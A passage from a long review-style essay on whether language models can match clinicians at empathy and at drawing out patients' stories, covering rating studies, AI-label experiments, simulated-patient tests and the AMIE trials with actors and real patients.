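| Dermatologists answering their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation between studies to real differences and not to chance. Even for GPT-4, which beat the human writers in all nine of its studies, the average is a poor guide to the next result. The pooled d for those nine was 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.163, and the variance of the true effects between studies was 0.19. The range that would probably contain the true effect in a new study is therefore

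1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.163²) ≈ −0.1 to 2.1

where 2.36 is the multiplier for nine studies. A hospital that tried GPT-4 on its own patients' questions might have found no advantage or an overwhelming one.

Some of the largest values also depend on how researchers calculated them. The d of 1.91 for Ayers and colleagues' study is the 1.5-point gap divided by a standard deviation of about 0.79, which is the spread of scores averaged over three raters. Averaging evens out differences between raters, so single raters' scores would vary more, and dividing by their larger standard deviation would give a smaller d.

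Both studies that favoured humans came from dermatology. In one, the last row of the table, physicians who rated the replies scored the dermatologists significantly higher than ChatGPT. Lay raters also preferred the dermatologists, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the other, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chat transcripts. Clinicians used more of them overall than Med-PaLM 2, a model designed for medical questions, though the model expressed compassion more often. This second study is weak evidence for either side, because nobody had instructed the model to write empathically and because counting phrases doesn't measure how readers judge a reply.

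*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, July 2026) pooled four studies and found a d of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). The review found no randomised trials. It adds less than its date suggests, because its search ended in March 2025 and Howcroft and colleagues had already pooled at least three of the four studies.

Later models have still received better ratings than physicians for their replies to Reddit questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alongside replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings in nine of ten domains, including empathy. The assessors also judged replies by GPT-5, the newer of the two models, unempathetic more often than Gemini's.

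### Who the human writers were

The physicians on Reddit were unpaid, and they were writing to strangers whose records they could not see and whom they would never treat. Their replies averaged 52 words, and a quarter had 17 words or fewer. These replies are weak evidence of how a doctor would tell her own patient about a lump.

Only two of Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies compared chatbots with clinicians who were answering their own patients and could see the patients' records. Those two gave d values of 0.48 and −0.99, both much less favourable to chatbots than the average. Two studies are too few to establish that knowing the patient eliminates the chatbots' advantage, but these two are the closest to ordinary care.

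Jeremy Howick, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, thinks the results reflect the state of medicine more than the abilities of machines. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025) points out that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records and must follow set protocols, and that at least a third of GPs report burnout. On this view, health systems have made doctors work like bots, so it is unsurprising that bots do better. Howick wants health systems to cut paperwork, lengthen consultations and train doctors more thoroughly in empathic communication.

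Working conditions probably explain some terse messages from clinics. They explain the Reddit results less well, because those volunteers had no quotas to meet or forms to fill in. Their replies are short mainly because short replies are normal on a forum. Howick's argument, like Kreitmair's, is a good reason to give doctors more time, but it does not help a patient who needs an answer right away.

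### Length and tone

In Ayers and colleagues' study, the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, four times as many as the physicians'. A longer reply has more room to sympathise, explain and advise, and raters may also take length itself as a sign of care. Ayers and colleagues checked the effect of length by looking only at the longer physician replies. Raters still preferred the chatbot in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, but this fell to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. This check is limited because the longest quarter began at only 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had 168 or more.

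Yong and Chua (2024) compared replies to complaints sent to a hospital. ChatGPT's averaged 238 words and the staff's 76. Each extra word went with a rise of 0.015 to 0.019 points on a ten-point scale. If length caused all of that rise, the 162 additional words would be worth between

162 × 0.015 ≈ 2.4 and 162 × 0.019 ≈ 3.1 points

of a four-point gap in median empathy scores (8 against 4). That is too generous to length, because ChatGPT wrote most of the long replies and the estimate therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of authorship. When Yong and Chua separated the two authors, length predicted higher scores only for the staff. Among ChatGPT's replies, the shorter ones did as well as the longer ones. On the other hand, a study of questions about breast reconstruction, which Howcroft and colleagues include, found a significant advantage for ChatGPT's full replies and none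 for its brief ones.

The cleaner method is to fix the length in advance. Two recent studies did so and got opposite results.

The first took place at the Mayo Clinic and aimed to compare patients' preferences when they knew who had written a statement and when they did not, according to the clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship*. Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, reports that an AI system and a palliative care physician followed the same writing instructions. People with cancer then chose between two brief empathic statements about their illness, and half of the surveys revealed who had written them. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 summary by the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), reports that 72.4% preferred the AI's statement. This figure is the share of people who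 chose the AI's words when they saw both statements, unlike the 73% from the meta-analysis.

These raters were seriously ill, and the human writers specialised in talking to such patients, so the result is harder to dismiss than one in which the AI outperformed Reddit volunteers. The CAPC summary suggests that positive language may explain the result. The AI's statements were uniformly positive, while the physicians' were negative. A sentence such as "I wish I had better news for you" would probably count as negative, although it acknowledges what the patient is losing. Many patients may prefer the brighter statement, but a single choice between two statements cannot show whether it serves them as well over the following months, when they have to decide about treatment.

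In the second study, the clinicians scored higher on empathy. Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, recruited 129 adults in an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia. Each patient read two explanations of their own diagnosis and treatment without knowing who wrote them. The treating ophthalmologist had written one as a routine discharge note, and GPT-5 had written the other from the same facts. The researchers put both into the same template and aimed for 130 to 150 words each. Patients gave the ophthalmologists 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5 3.97 (d of about 0.46). Ratings for clarity, usefulness and trust did not differ significantly, and preferences divided almost evenly: 36.4% chose the clinician's text, 33.3% chose GPT-5's, and the rest had no preference.

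This is one of the few experiments in which patients rated text about themselves. The prompt severely limited GPT-5, however. It asked for a warm tone but prescribed a list of headings, restricted the content to what was in the clinician's notes, and ruled out a closing remark. The ophthalmologist had also just met the patient and could choose words that suited their conversation. The task at the Mayo Clinic was to write something sympathetic, while the task in Split was to explain eye drops, so the two results may show only that models do best when they are asked solely to express sympathy.

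### Who does the rating, and what they see

Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies used only proxy raters. Ayers and colleagues' raters were also authors of the paper. They did not know who had written each reply, but a 200-word answer beside a 20-word one is a strong hint. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT, three evaluators identified between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. Concealing the author may therefore achieve little when the styles differ so much. This could bias the scores either way, because raters who expect AI to do well may score it generously, but people in general tend to mark a reply down once they believe a machine wrote it.

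Clinicians and patients may also want different things from a message. Richter and colleagues describe the German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, in which 64 patients rated answers from a panel of specialists and from ChatGPT, which had been instructed to reply as a physician would. The patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 for empathy and the specialists 2.70. Physicians who checked the answers judged a few of ChatGPT's to be potentially harmful, though fewer than they did of the specialists' answers. The patients could not identify the potentially harmful answers and rated them highly too.

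People do not always prefer the more empathic answer overall. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases and ChatGPT's in 34.9%. They found the physicians' advice more useful.

In 14 of the 15 studies, the researchers used measures that nobody had validated, usually a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" (Howick's article says the researchers used validated tools, which contradicts the review he helped to write.) The exception was the study of multiple sclerosis, in which 1,133 people with the disease completed the CARE measure. They scored ChatGPT 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50 (the d of 0.15 in the table). A friendly opening can raise the rating on a single question about friendliness, but it should have less effect on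 a score that also depends on whether the writer seems to have listened and made a plan. However, this one study tested GPT-3.5 on only four common questions, so it cannot show that better questionnaires would eliminate the gap in other studies.

All the raters judged only writing. Howcroft and colleagues note that empathy in a consultation also depends on gestures such as nodding and leaning forward. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence about in-person visits than about patient portal messages, where clinicians cannot use gestures.

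Raters in these experiments usually judged one reply at a time. One exception, reviewed by Richter and colleagues, is a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Its raters scored ChatGPT and specialists almost equally for empathy, at 3.98 and 3.95, but when they read excerpts from consultations with several exchanges, they found ChatGPT less empathic and worse overall. The researchers suspected that it missed emotional cues that developed over the conversation. Repetition can also make a chatbot seem less empathic. A patient might be touched the first time it tells him that his worry is understandable, but irritated the sixth time. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024), a review of studies from 2023, lists repeated empathic phrases among the early models' faults.

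### Separating the words from the author's name

Ayers and colleagues did not tell raters who had written each reply, but patients who use a chatbot know that it is one. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, therefore varied the actual author and the stated author separately. They took 65 of the Reddit questions with their original replies. Each participant read one question and either ChatGPT's or the physician's reply, and was told that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The stated author was false in two of the four combinations. Participants, who all lived in the United States, imagined that they were the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

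The table shows the average empathy ratings from 1,454 people.

| Actual author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the wording | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

Each column compares the two sets of replies under the same label. The average effect of the wording is therefore

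(1.07 + 0.97) / 2 = 1.02 points

Each row keeps the replies the same and changes the label, which gives an average effect of

(0.35 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.30 points

The wording affected ratings more than three times as much as the label did. The difference between 0.35 and 0.25 was no larger than chance would produce, so the two effects added up. Correctly labeled chatbot replies still scored higher than correctly labeled physician replies, 3.30 to 2.58. Labeling reduced the chatbot replies' advantage by 0.30, from 1.02 to 0.72.

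Relative to the wording, the label mattered more for trust than for empathy. On the same scale, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT's replies at 3.94 when they believed a physician had written them and 3.58 when they believed a chatbot had, compared with 3.12 and 2.76 for the physicians' replies. The difference in wording changed trust by 0.82 points and the label changed it by 0.36, or 44% as much. For empathy, the label's effect was 29% of the wording's. Readers seem more willing to accept that a machine can sound kind than to rely on what it tells them.

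When Ruben and colleagues first checked whether they could reproduce the earlier result, they found a smaller gap between ChatGPT and the physicians, 3.25 against 2.60, so one point may overstate the effect of the wording. Of the 2,484 people they recruited, they kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered the stated author. Patients who skim past a disclosure at the bottom of a message will react to it less strongly. Among the people who remained, 978 had read that a physician was the author and 476 that a chatbot was. If the exclusions caused this imbalance, the groups may have differed in more than the label.

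Ruben and colleagues also tried to find out what the raters were responding to. Eleven undergraduates, who did not know the study involved AI, coded every reply for 13 features. The biggest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. The physicians' replies scored 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3, and ChatGPT's scored 1.11. ChatGPT's replies also contained far more signs of active listening, collaborative language, encouragement to follow up, and clear structure (d between 1.38 and 1.57). The differences were smaller for validation of the patient's feelings (d = 0.79), praise for seeking help (0.66), and reassurance (0.44), the kinds of phrases people usually think of as artificial empathy. The physicians used slightly more directive language, and the two used equal amounts of jargon.

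Saying sorry therefore explained only part of ChatGPT's advantage. Its replies also seemed unhurried, and ChatGPT was under no time pressure. The features the coders recorded explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings among the physicians' replies but only 22% among ChatGPT's, probably because ChatGPT's replies were more alike, so their ratings varied less.

The coders scored what a reply looked like, which does not always reflect how well its author understood the question. One of the 65 questions came from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowing of the aorta. The patient had read that people who were not treated as infants live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". The physician addressed the figure directly, explaining that it concerned people who never get treated and that "YOU are not a statistic". ChatGPT's reply called the anxiety understandable, described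 the condition and its treatment, and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but did not mention the figure. A coder could mark both replies as validation or reassurance, although in this pair only the physician appears to have identified what was frightening the patient.

Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation would continue. There were only 12 among the original 195, so including them would hardly have changed the averages. But the exclusion shows a limit of the method. If the driver wrote that his father had lost a leg, the most empathic reply might be "What happened to him?" Raters who see one message and never learn the answer would probably score that question below four paragraphs of explanation. Their ratings measure whether a writer sounds as if they have listened, but not whether the reply gets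 the patient to say more.

### What an AI label does

In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, both the label and the wording varied. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, varied only the label. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, they attributed messages, all written by AI, to either a human or AI. According to a summary by the Hebrew University Psychology Department (2025), where some of the team work, people found identical messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them.

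Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants' positive feelings fell significantly when they thought AI might have helped to write or edit a person's reply. This fits the idea, raised by Inzlicht and colleagues, that people feel cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them. A reader who suspects AI was involved can't tell how much effort the same words took. The finding does not prove that effort is the reason, since people may also distrust AI.

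The penalty was smaller among patients reading about routine medical matters. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of an advisory committee at Duke University Health System, nearly all current or past patients. The members read invented exchanges with a clinician about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect, or a scan that might show cancer. Three physicians wrote one set of replies as they usually would, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other, with minimal corrections by doctors. The researchers told members that the author was human or AI, truthfully or not, or didn't mention the author.

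Replies written by AI raised satisfaction by 0.30 points on a five-point scale and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. Labeling a reply as AI rather than human lowered satisfaction by 0.13. As in Ruben and colleagues' study, the two effects were independent. The label's effect also did not depend significantly on whether the message concerned a refill or a possible cancer. The researchers had expected patients to accept AI more easily for minor matters.

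The gain from AI wording here was less than half that in Ruben and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ, but one would expect a smaller gain if Reddit volunteers had made ChatGPT look unusually good. The physicians here, by contrast, knew they were writing to an imaginary patient in their own clinic.

Cavalier and colleagues also found no significant difference between a human label and no label at all. Readers apparently assume that a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. Patients therefore give an undisclosed AI draft credit they mean for their doctor, which is part of what critics of simulated empathy call deception. In this study, disclosure would lower satisfaction only slightly, since 78.0% of participants were satisfied with messages under an AI label and 82.0% with messages under a human one.

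Whether labelling a reply as AI-written removes AI's advantage depends on how large that advantage was. Ruben and colleagues cite an experiment in which recipients felt more heard by AI's replies than by people's when they did not know the author, but less heard once they did. Howcroft and colleagues mention emotional support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their lead after disclosure. By contrast, Richter and colleagues describe four experiments, with 556 participants, in which people rated AI's supportive messages as more compassionate than those of expert counsellors even when they knew the source. These findings are compatible, because if a label lowers ratings by about 0.3 points, AI will keep most of a one-point lead over hurried volunteers but lose a 0.3-point lead over someone who writes with care.

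### Choosing a human listener

In all these experiments, the researchers chose whose reply each participant read. When people can choose, they tend to choose a person. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a paradox in how people respond to AI. Readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but they rate the same language lower when they believe AI produced it. They also still prefer empathy from a person, even when they have rated AI higher or would have to wait. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately, according to Workplace Insight.

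The rating and the choice can conflict because they measure different things. A rating measures how empathic a reader finds a text, while a person choosing a listener may also care about having another human know what happened to them. Similarly, someone can think a printed card is better written than a friend's note and still keep the note. Being known by another human is close to what Kreitmair calls recognition. The experiments provide some evidence that ordinary people want recognition and will give something up for it, but they do not show that it is necessary for good care, which was her stronger claim.

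These experiments also do not show that patients will wait for a human reply in practice. Volunteers are not worrying about a symptom of their own, and saying that one would wait two weeks is easier than waiting. Delay is harder for someone whose chest hurts or who cannot sleep for worry about a scan. And people who use a chatbot because they have no doctor do not face the choice that Rubin and colleagues offered, between a quick reply from a machine and a later one that will certainly come from a person.

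## Studies of whether language models can draw out a patient's story

In the rating experiments, patients had finished writing before anyone replied, but a doctor taking a history has to draw out the account first. When the driver mentioned his father's leg, his doctor had to notice the remark, judge that it mattered more than her next question, and choose between asking about it and waiting a few seconds to see whether he would go on. If she had moved on to his diet, he might never have said what he feared, and nobody reading the notes would have known anything was missing.

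Testing whether a model can elicit a story is harder than testing whether it can answer a question. Raters can check a reply against the message that prompted it, but to check a conversation, researchers need to know what the patient could have said. They can write the story themselves and give it to an actor, or ask the patient afterwards.

### How soon doctors interrupt

Doctors set a fairly low standard for a language model to meet, at least in the opening minute of a visit. *The Effect of Physician Behavior on the Collection of Data* (Beckman and Frankel, 1984) analysed recordings of 74 visits and found that patients completed their opening statement in only 23% of them. Doctors redirected the others after an average of 18 seconds. *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, 1999) found little improvement, with 28% of patients finishing and doctors redirecting the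 others after an average of 23 seconds. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reported that clinicians invited patients to set out their concerns in only 36% of 112 recorded encounters. When they did, they interrupted two-thirds of the patients, after a median of 11 seconds.

Letting patients finish takes little time. In *Spontaneous talking time at start of consultation in outpatient clinic* (2002), Langewitz, Denz and colleagues asked doctors at a Swiss hospital clinic not to interrupt. Their 335 patients talked for an average of 92 seconds, and 78% had finished within two minutes.

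A text-based chatbot cannot interrupt patients in this way, because it replies only after they press send. But many of the interruptions in these studies were questions about the first complaint the patient mentioned, and a chatbot can ask such a question right after the first message. A doctor who suspects that a patient has more to say can look up and wait silently, whereas a chatbot answers every message, even when the patient has sent only part of something difficult to say.

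### A prompt that asks for storytelling

The least realistic of the recent experiments involved no conversation with a patient. In *Unlikely Storyteller*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short instruction based on narrative medicine changes how a language model writes. They sampled 1,000 consultations from haodf.com, a Chinese website where patients consult doctors in writing, and had OpenAI's o3-mini answer each patient's query twice. One prompt included a paragraph asking for storytelling, empathy, personalisation and clarity, and the other did not. They compared the answers with the doctors' original replies.

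A language model labelled features of all the replies, and an expert in health communication reviewed and corrected the labels. The table shows the main results. The first three rows are averages per consultation, and the other rows show the share of replies with each feature.

| Feature of the reply | Doctors | Model without the prompt | Model with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors, analogies and brief illustrative stories | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.67 |
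| Statements of emotional support | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Explanations of medical terms | 0.30 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| Links the patient's emotion to the symptoms or situation | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Takes account of the patient's preferences | 15.0% | 20.6% | 54.2% |
| Organises the explanation around the patient's experience | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |

The doctors made no supportive statement in 93.2% of their replies and explained no medical terms in 81.1%. Some of the prompt's effects could also help patients directly. For example, a reply is more useful when it explains a medical term and what the term means for the next step.

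However, the experiment is weak evidence about stories. The prompt asked for certain features and the coders then counted them, so the result mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The coders also counted as storytelling something the writer does for the patient, such as comparing an artery to a pipe. Narrative competence begins with taking in the patient's story, and a writer can produce four metaphors per reply without noticing the patient's most important remark.

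The figure of 99.1% is evidence against understanding, because it is unlikely that nearly all of 1,000 people writing to a doctor had expressed a worry that needed validating. A reader who had understood each message would presumably have validated only some of them. The doctors were selective in roughly this way. Wang and colleagues found that the few metaphors the doctors used tended to come after several follow-up questions, or when the patient was anxious or the matter urgent. They conclude that the next step is to teach models when to use such language, and they warn that patients may come to find uniform empathy scripted.

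The coders had no category for questions to the patient. The model worked from a language model's summary of each query, so it could not respond to hints that the summary left out. No patients rated the replies.

### From case summaries to conversations

Medical exam questions usually give all the facts needed for a diagnosis in one paragraph. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they have to obtain those facts by asking. They used 2,000 written cases and had a second AI system play the patient in each one. The model under test had to interview this simulated patient and then make a diagnosis.

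GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis for about 82% of the cases when it read the full summary and had a list of options. Its accuracy fell to about 49% without the options, and to about 26% when it also had to gather the facts through conversation. The first drop, of 33 percentage points, reflects recall and reasoning, because GPT-4 still had all the facts. The further drop of 23 points came from having to conduct the interview, either because GPT-4 failed to ask for something or because it handled scattered answers less well than an orderly paragraph.

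*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied the method to questions from neurosurgical board examinations, and accuracy again dropped when the case became a conversation. According to the article, active questioning is hard for humans as well as for models, but comparing models with one another cannot show whether this is true.

In *AgentClinic*, a similar test that did include doctors, eleven models and three physicians each had up to 20 exchanges to question a simulated patient and order tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the cases correctly, GPT-4 51.6% and the physicians 54%. With only three physicians, the margin of error on their figure was 28.5 points, so they might have been far better or far worse than any of the models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest,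 but the finding that a high score on written cases is a poor guide to skill in an interview still holds.

Simulated patients are easier to interview than real ones because they answer the model's questions in full sentences and without embarrassment. The interview is also less realistic, because a simulated driver who gives his father's medical history on request was never hoping to avoid the question.

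### AMIE with patient actors

Medical schools have long tested students on actors who play patients from a script. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google researchers Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a language model called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Actors in Canada and India played 159 patients. Each simulated patient had two text chats in random order, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors. The actors did not know which was which. Each chat lasted up to 20 minutes, after which the actors rated it. Specialists rated the transcripts and the diagnoses.

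This version of AMIE was built on PaLM 2, an older Google model. Its developers trained it partly on nearly 100,000 transcripts of real medical visits and partly on conversations in which copies of the model played the doctor, the patient and a critic. Before each reply, it summarised the patient's information, listed possible diagnoses, noted missing information and drafted a question. It then revised the draft, checking it for empathy among other things.

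AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The actors rated it significantly higher on 25 of 26 measures of the conversation, including those for empathy. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 of the simulated patients. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, but found no significant difference in whether AMIE and the doctors made things up or referred patients appropriately for more urgent care.

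Tu and colleagues then tested whether AMIE had diagnosed patients more accurately than the doctors because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. They had AMIE diagnose the same patients from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors both times, so the doctors must have collected enough information for a better diagnosis than they made. AMIE and the doctors also drew a similar number of words from the actors, and both had usually obtained what they needed within the first ten turns. The researchers concluded that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it.

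The comparison of AMIE with doctors is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can take a competent history. But it counted only information that helped with the diagnosis. If a doctor had learned that an actor's character was afraid of losing his job, and AMIE had not, the difference would not have counted unless the fear changed the list of likely diseases.

The empathy ratings call for more caution. AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors, in a more orderly format, and Tu and colleagues suggest that the actors may have taken this as a sign of time and effort. The experiments with written replies had the same problem with length. The doctors were also unused to live text chat with patients and had only two practice sessions, whereas AMIE's developers had trained it for this task.

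An actor's story is also complete before the conversation begins, because a script sets out what the patient will reveal and what worries him. But Ms Lambert did not fully know how anguished she was until she read Charon's account of her visit. Tests with actors can show whether a system finds what is hidden in a script, but they are much less able to show whether it helps a patient discover what he wants to say. In separate simulations with AI patients, AMIE did worse with patients who had low English literacy, a group that is among those who most need help telling their story.

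### When members of the public do the describing

Actors in a medical examination know how patients usually present, and many of those in the AMIE study were medical students, residents or nurse practitioners. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,298 ordinary adults in Britain. They gave participants descriptions drawn from ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three models from 2024, or whatever the participant would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

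The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models. The table compares the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better on either task than people who used their own methods. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, so the failure must have happened in the conversation.

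The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Participants often left out details they had in front of them, and the models answered without asking for enough of the missing information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. The rate at which relevant conditions were identified fell by about 30 percentage points between the models working alone and their suggestions to participants, and by about another 30 between those suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models often suggested several possibilities, some of them wrong, and participants had no good way to choose among them.

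A doctor would try to prevent both losses. If the driver tells her only that he is tired, she asks about thirst. After explaining the diagnosis, she can check that he understood by asking him to say in his own words what he will do next. The models in this study mostly left participants to decide what was relevant, which is the part of the work that people without medical training do worst.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. This is a serious problem for the tests by Johri and colleagues and for AgentClinic, because a model that interviews a simulated patient well may still fail with a person who forgets to mention the stiff neck. It is a smaller problem for the AMIE study, which used human actors, although the actors had learned their parts.

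Bean and colleagues' study was also partly artificial, because its participants were not ill. Someone with a severe headache may describe it more vividly than someone reading about one, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models may also ask better questions. AMIE's developers designed it to lead the conversation, while the general-purpose chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study mostly responded to what people typed. This difference could matter as much as any difference in medical knowledge.

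### AMIE with 100 real patients

Google researchers and doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). They recruited patients who had booked an urgent care visit at the hospital's primary care practice between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE, which took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

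This AMIE was a different system from the one the actors had used. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without special medical training, and its medical behaviour came from instructions that took it through five phases of the conversation, from introductions to final questions. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

A supervising doctor watched every conversation live by screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to do so. Supervisors addressed the patient on three occasions, once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live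 Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it leaves room for a risk that would matter in ordinary use. If the true chance of a stop is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent conversations is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that would still give this result 5% of the time is

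p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So, based on this study, problems could occur in as many as about 3 in 100 conversations. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and at that rate about 43 of them would have needed a supervisor to step in. The patients were also relatively low-risk. Staff had already established that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

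#### Diagnoses and plans

Of the 100 patients who finished a conversation, 98 went on to their appointment and were included in the results. Eight weeks later, doctors reviewed these patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 cases (90%), and its top diagnosis was right in 55 (56%). Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists and the clinicians' lists about equally. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

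The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) says this is because AMIE could not see the patient's record or carry out an examination, and had no experience of working in that clinic. This explanation is reasonable, and some of those gaps are easy to close. But practicality also depends on the patient's life. The driver's plan, for example, has to work in a van, and a system can learn that only by asking him.

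The comparison between AMIE and the clinicians was not fully independent, because the clinicians received AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. Their own lists may have benefited from it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, the researchers would have counted AMIE as right partly because the clinician had followed it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, but they may have been easier to diagnose. Its accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

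#### What patients and doctors thought

After talking to AMIE, patients had a more positive attitude towards AI, and this persisted after they had seen the doctor. The twenty who gave interviews often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like, and said its plain language and detailed questions made them feel understood. Some found it less intimidating than a clinic. On a standard patient survey, fewer than 10% of patients gave an unfavourable rating on any item, but many were neutral about whether AMIE was honest and whether it would keep their information confidential.

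These are among the few ratings of empathy in this field that come from real patients after a conversation about their own illness. But before patients filled in the questionnaire, the supervising doctor spoke to them, answered their concerns and corrected any mistakes, so some of the goodwill in their ratings may have been for the doctor. Doctors who later read the transcripts tended to rate the conversations more favourably than the patients did, which is another reason to distrust proxy raters.

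The clinicians who saw the patients were mostly positive. They completed surveys for 60 visits but had no chance to read AMIE's material for 16 of them. In the other 44, they found it helpful in preparing for 33 visits (75%) and thought it had or probably had changed what they did in 57%. They rated it somewhat harmful once. Ten of them said in interviews that they now spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. They also said that patients arrived with a coherent story, and they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student.

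Charon might have mixed feelings about that coherence. The supervisors praised AMIE for steering unfocused accounts towards the key clinical details, which saves time and probably helps with diagnosis, but Charon tries to avoid sorting a patient's story so early. If AMIE had tidied the account of the woman with the bunion, her doctor might have received an excellent history of her toe and missed the rest of her story. The supervisors also worried, among other things, that clinicians might fix too early on a diagnosis AMIE had suggested and that AMIE might encourage anxious patients' fears by validating them too readily.

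In 43 of the 98 conversations, the reviewers judged that leaving out family history was acceptable. That is sound medicine for most urgent complaints, since a sore throat does not require questions about the patient's parents. But the driver's doctor learned about the amputation from a routine question about his family. An interviewer who asks only what the diagnosis needs will be efficient but will hear fewer remarks like the driver's.

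Two patients whom the researchers had to exclude after they had started a conversation with AMIE, one for a matter related to pregnancy and one for a mental health concern, offer some evidence on the other side. Both really wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in the clinic's records, and this came out in the chat. Perhaps AMIE drew it out, or perhaps these patients would have told anyone who asked an open question. Either way, they were able to raise it in a text conversation with a machine.

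#### What text chat and the missing comparison leave open

Typing limits which patients can tell their stories and how they tell them. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer and enough English to use the system. Older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly, and the participants were younger than the practice's urgent care patients overall. Text also hides physical signs such as shortness of breath. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports that Google has since tried AMIE in live video consultations, but in simulated settings. A system that detects a pause would still need a way to determine whether and how to respond.

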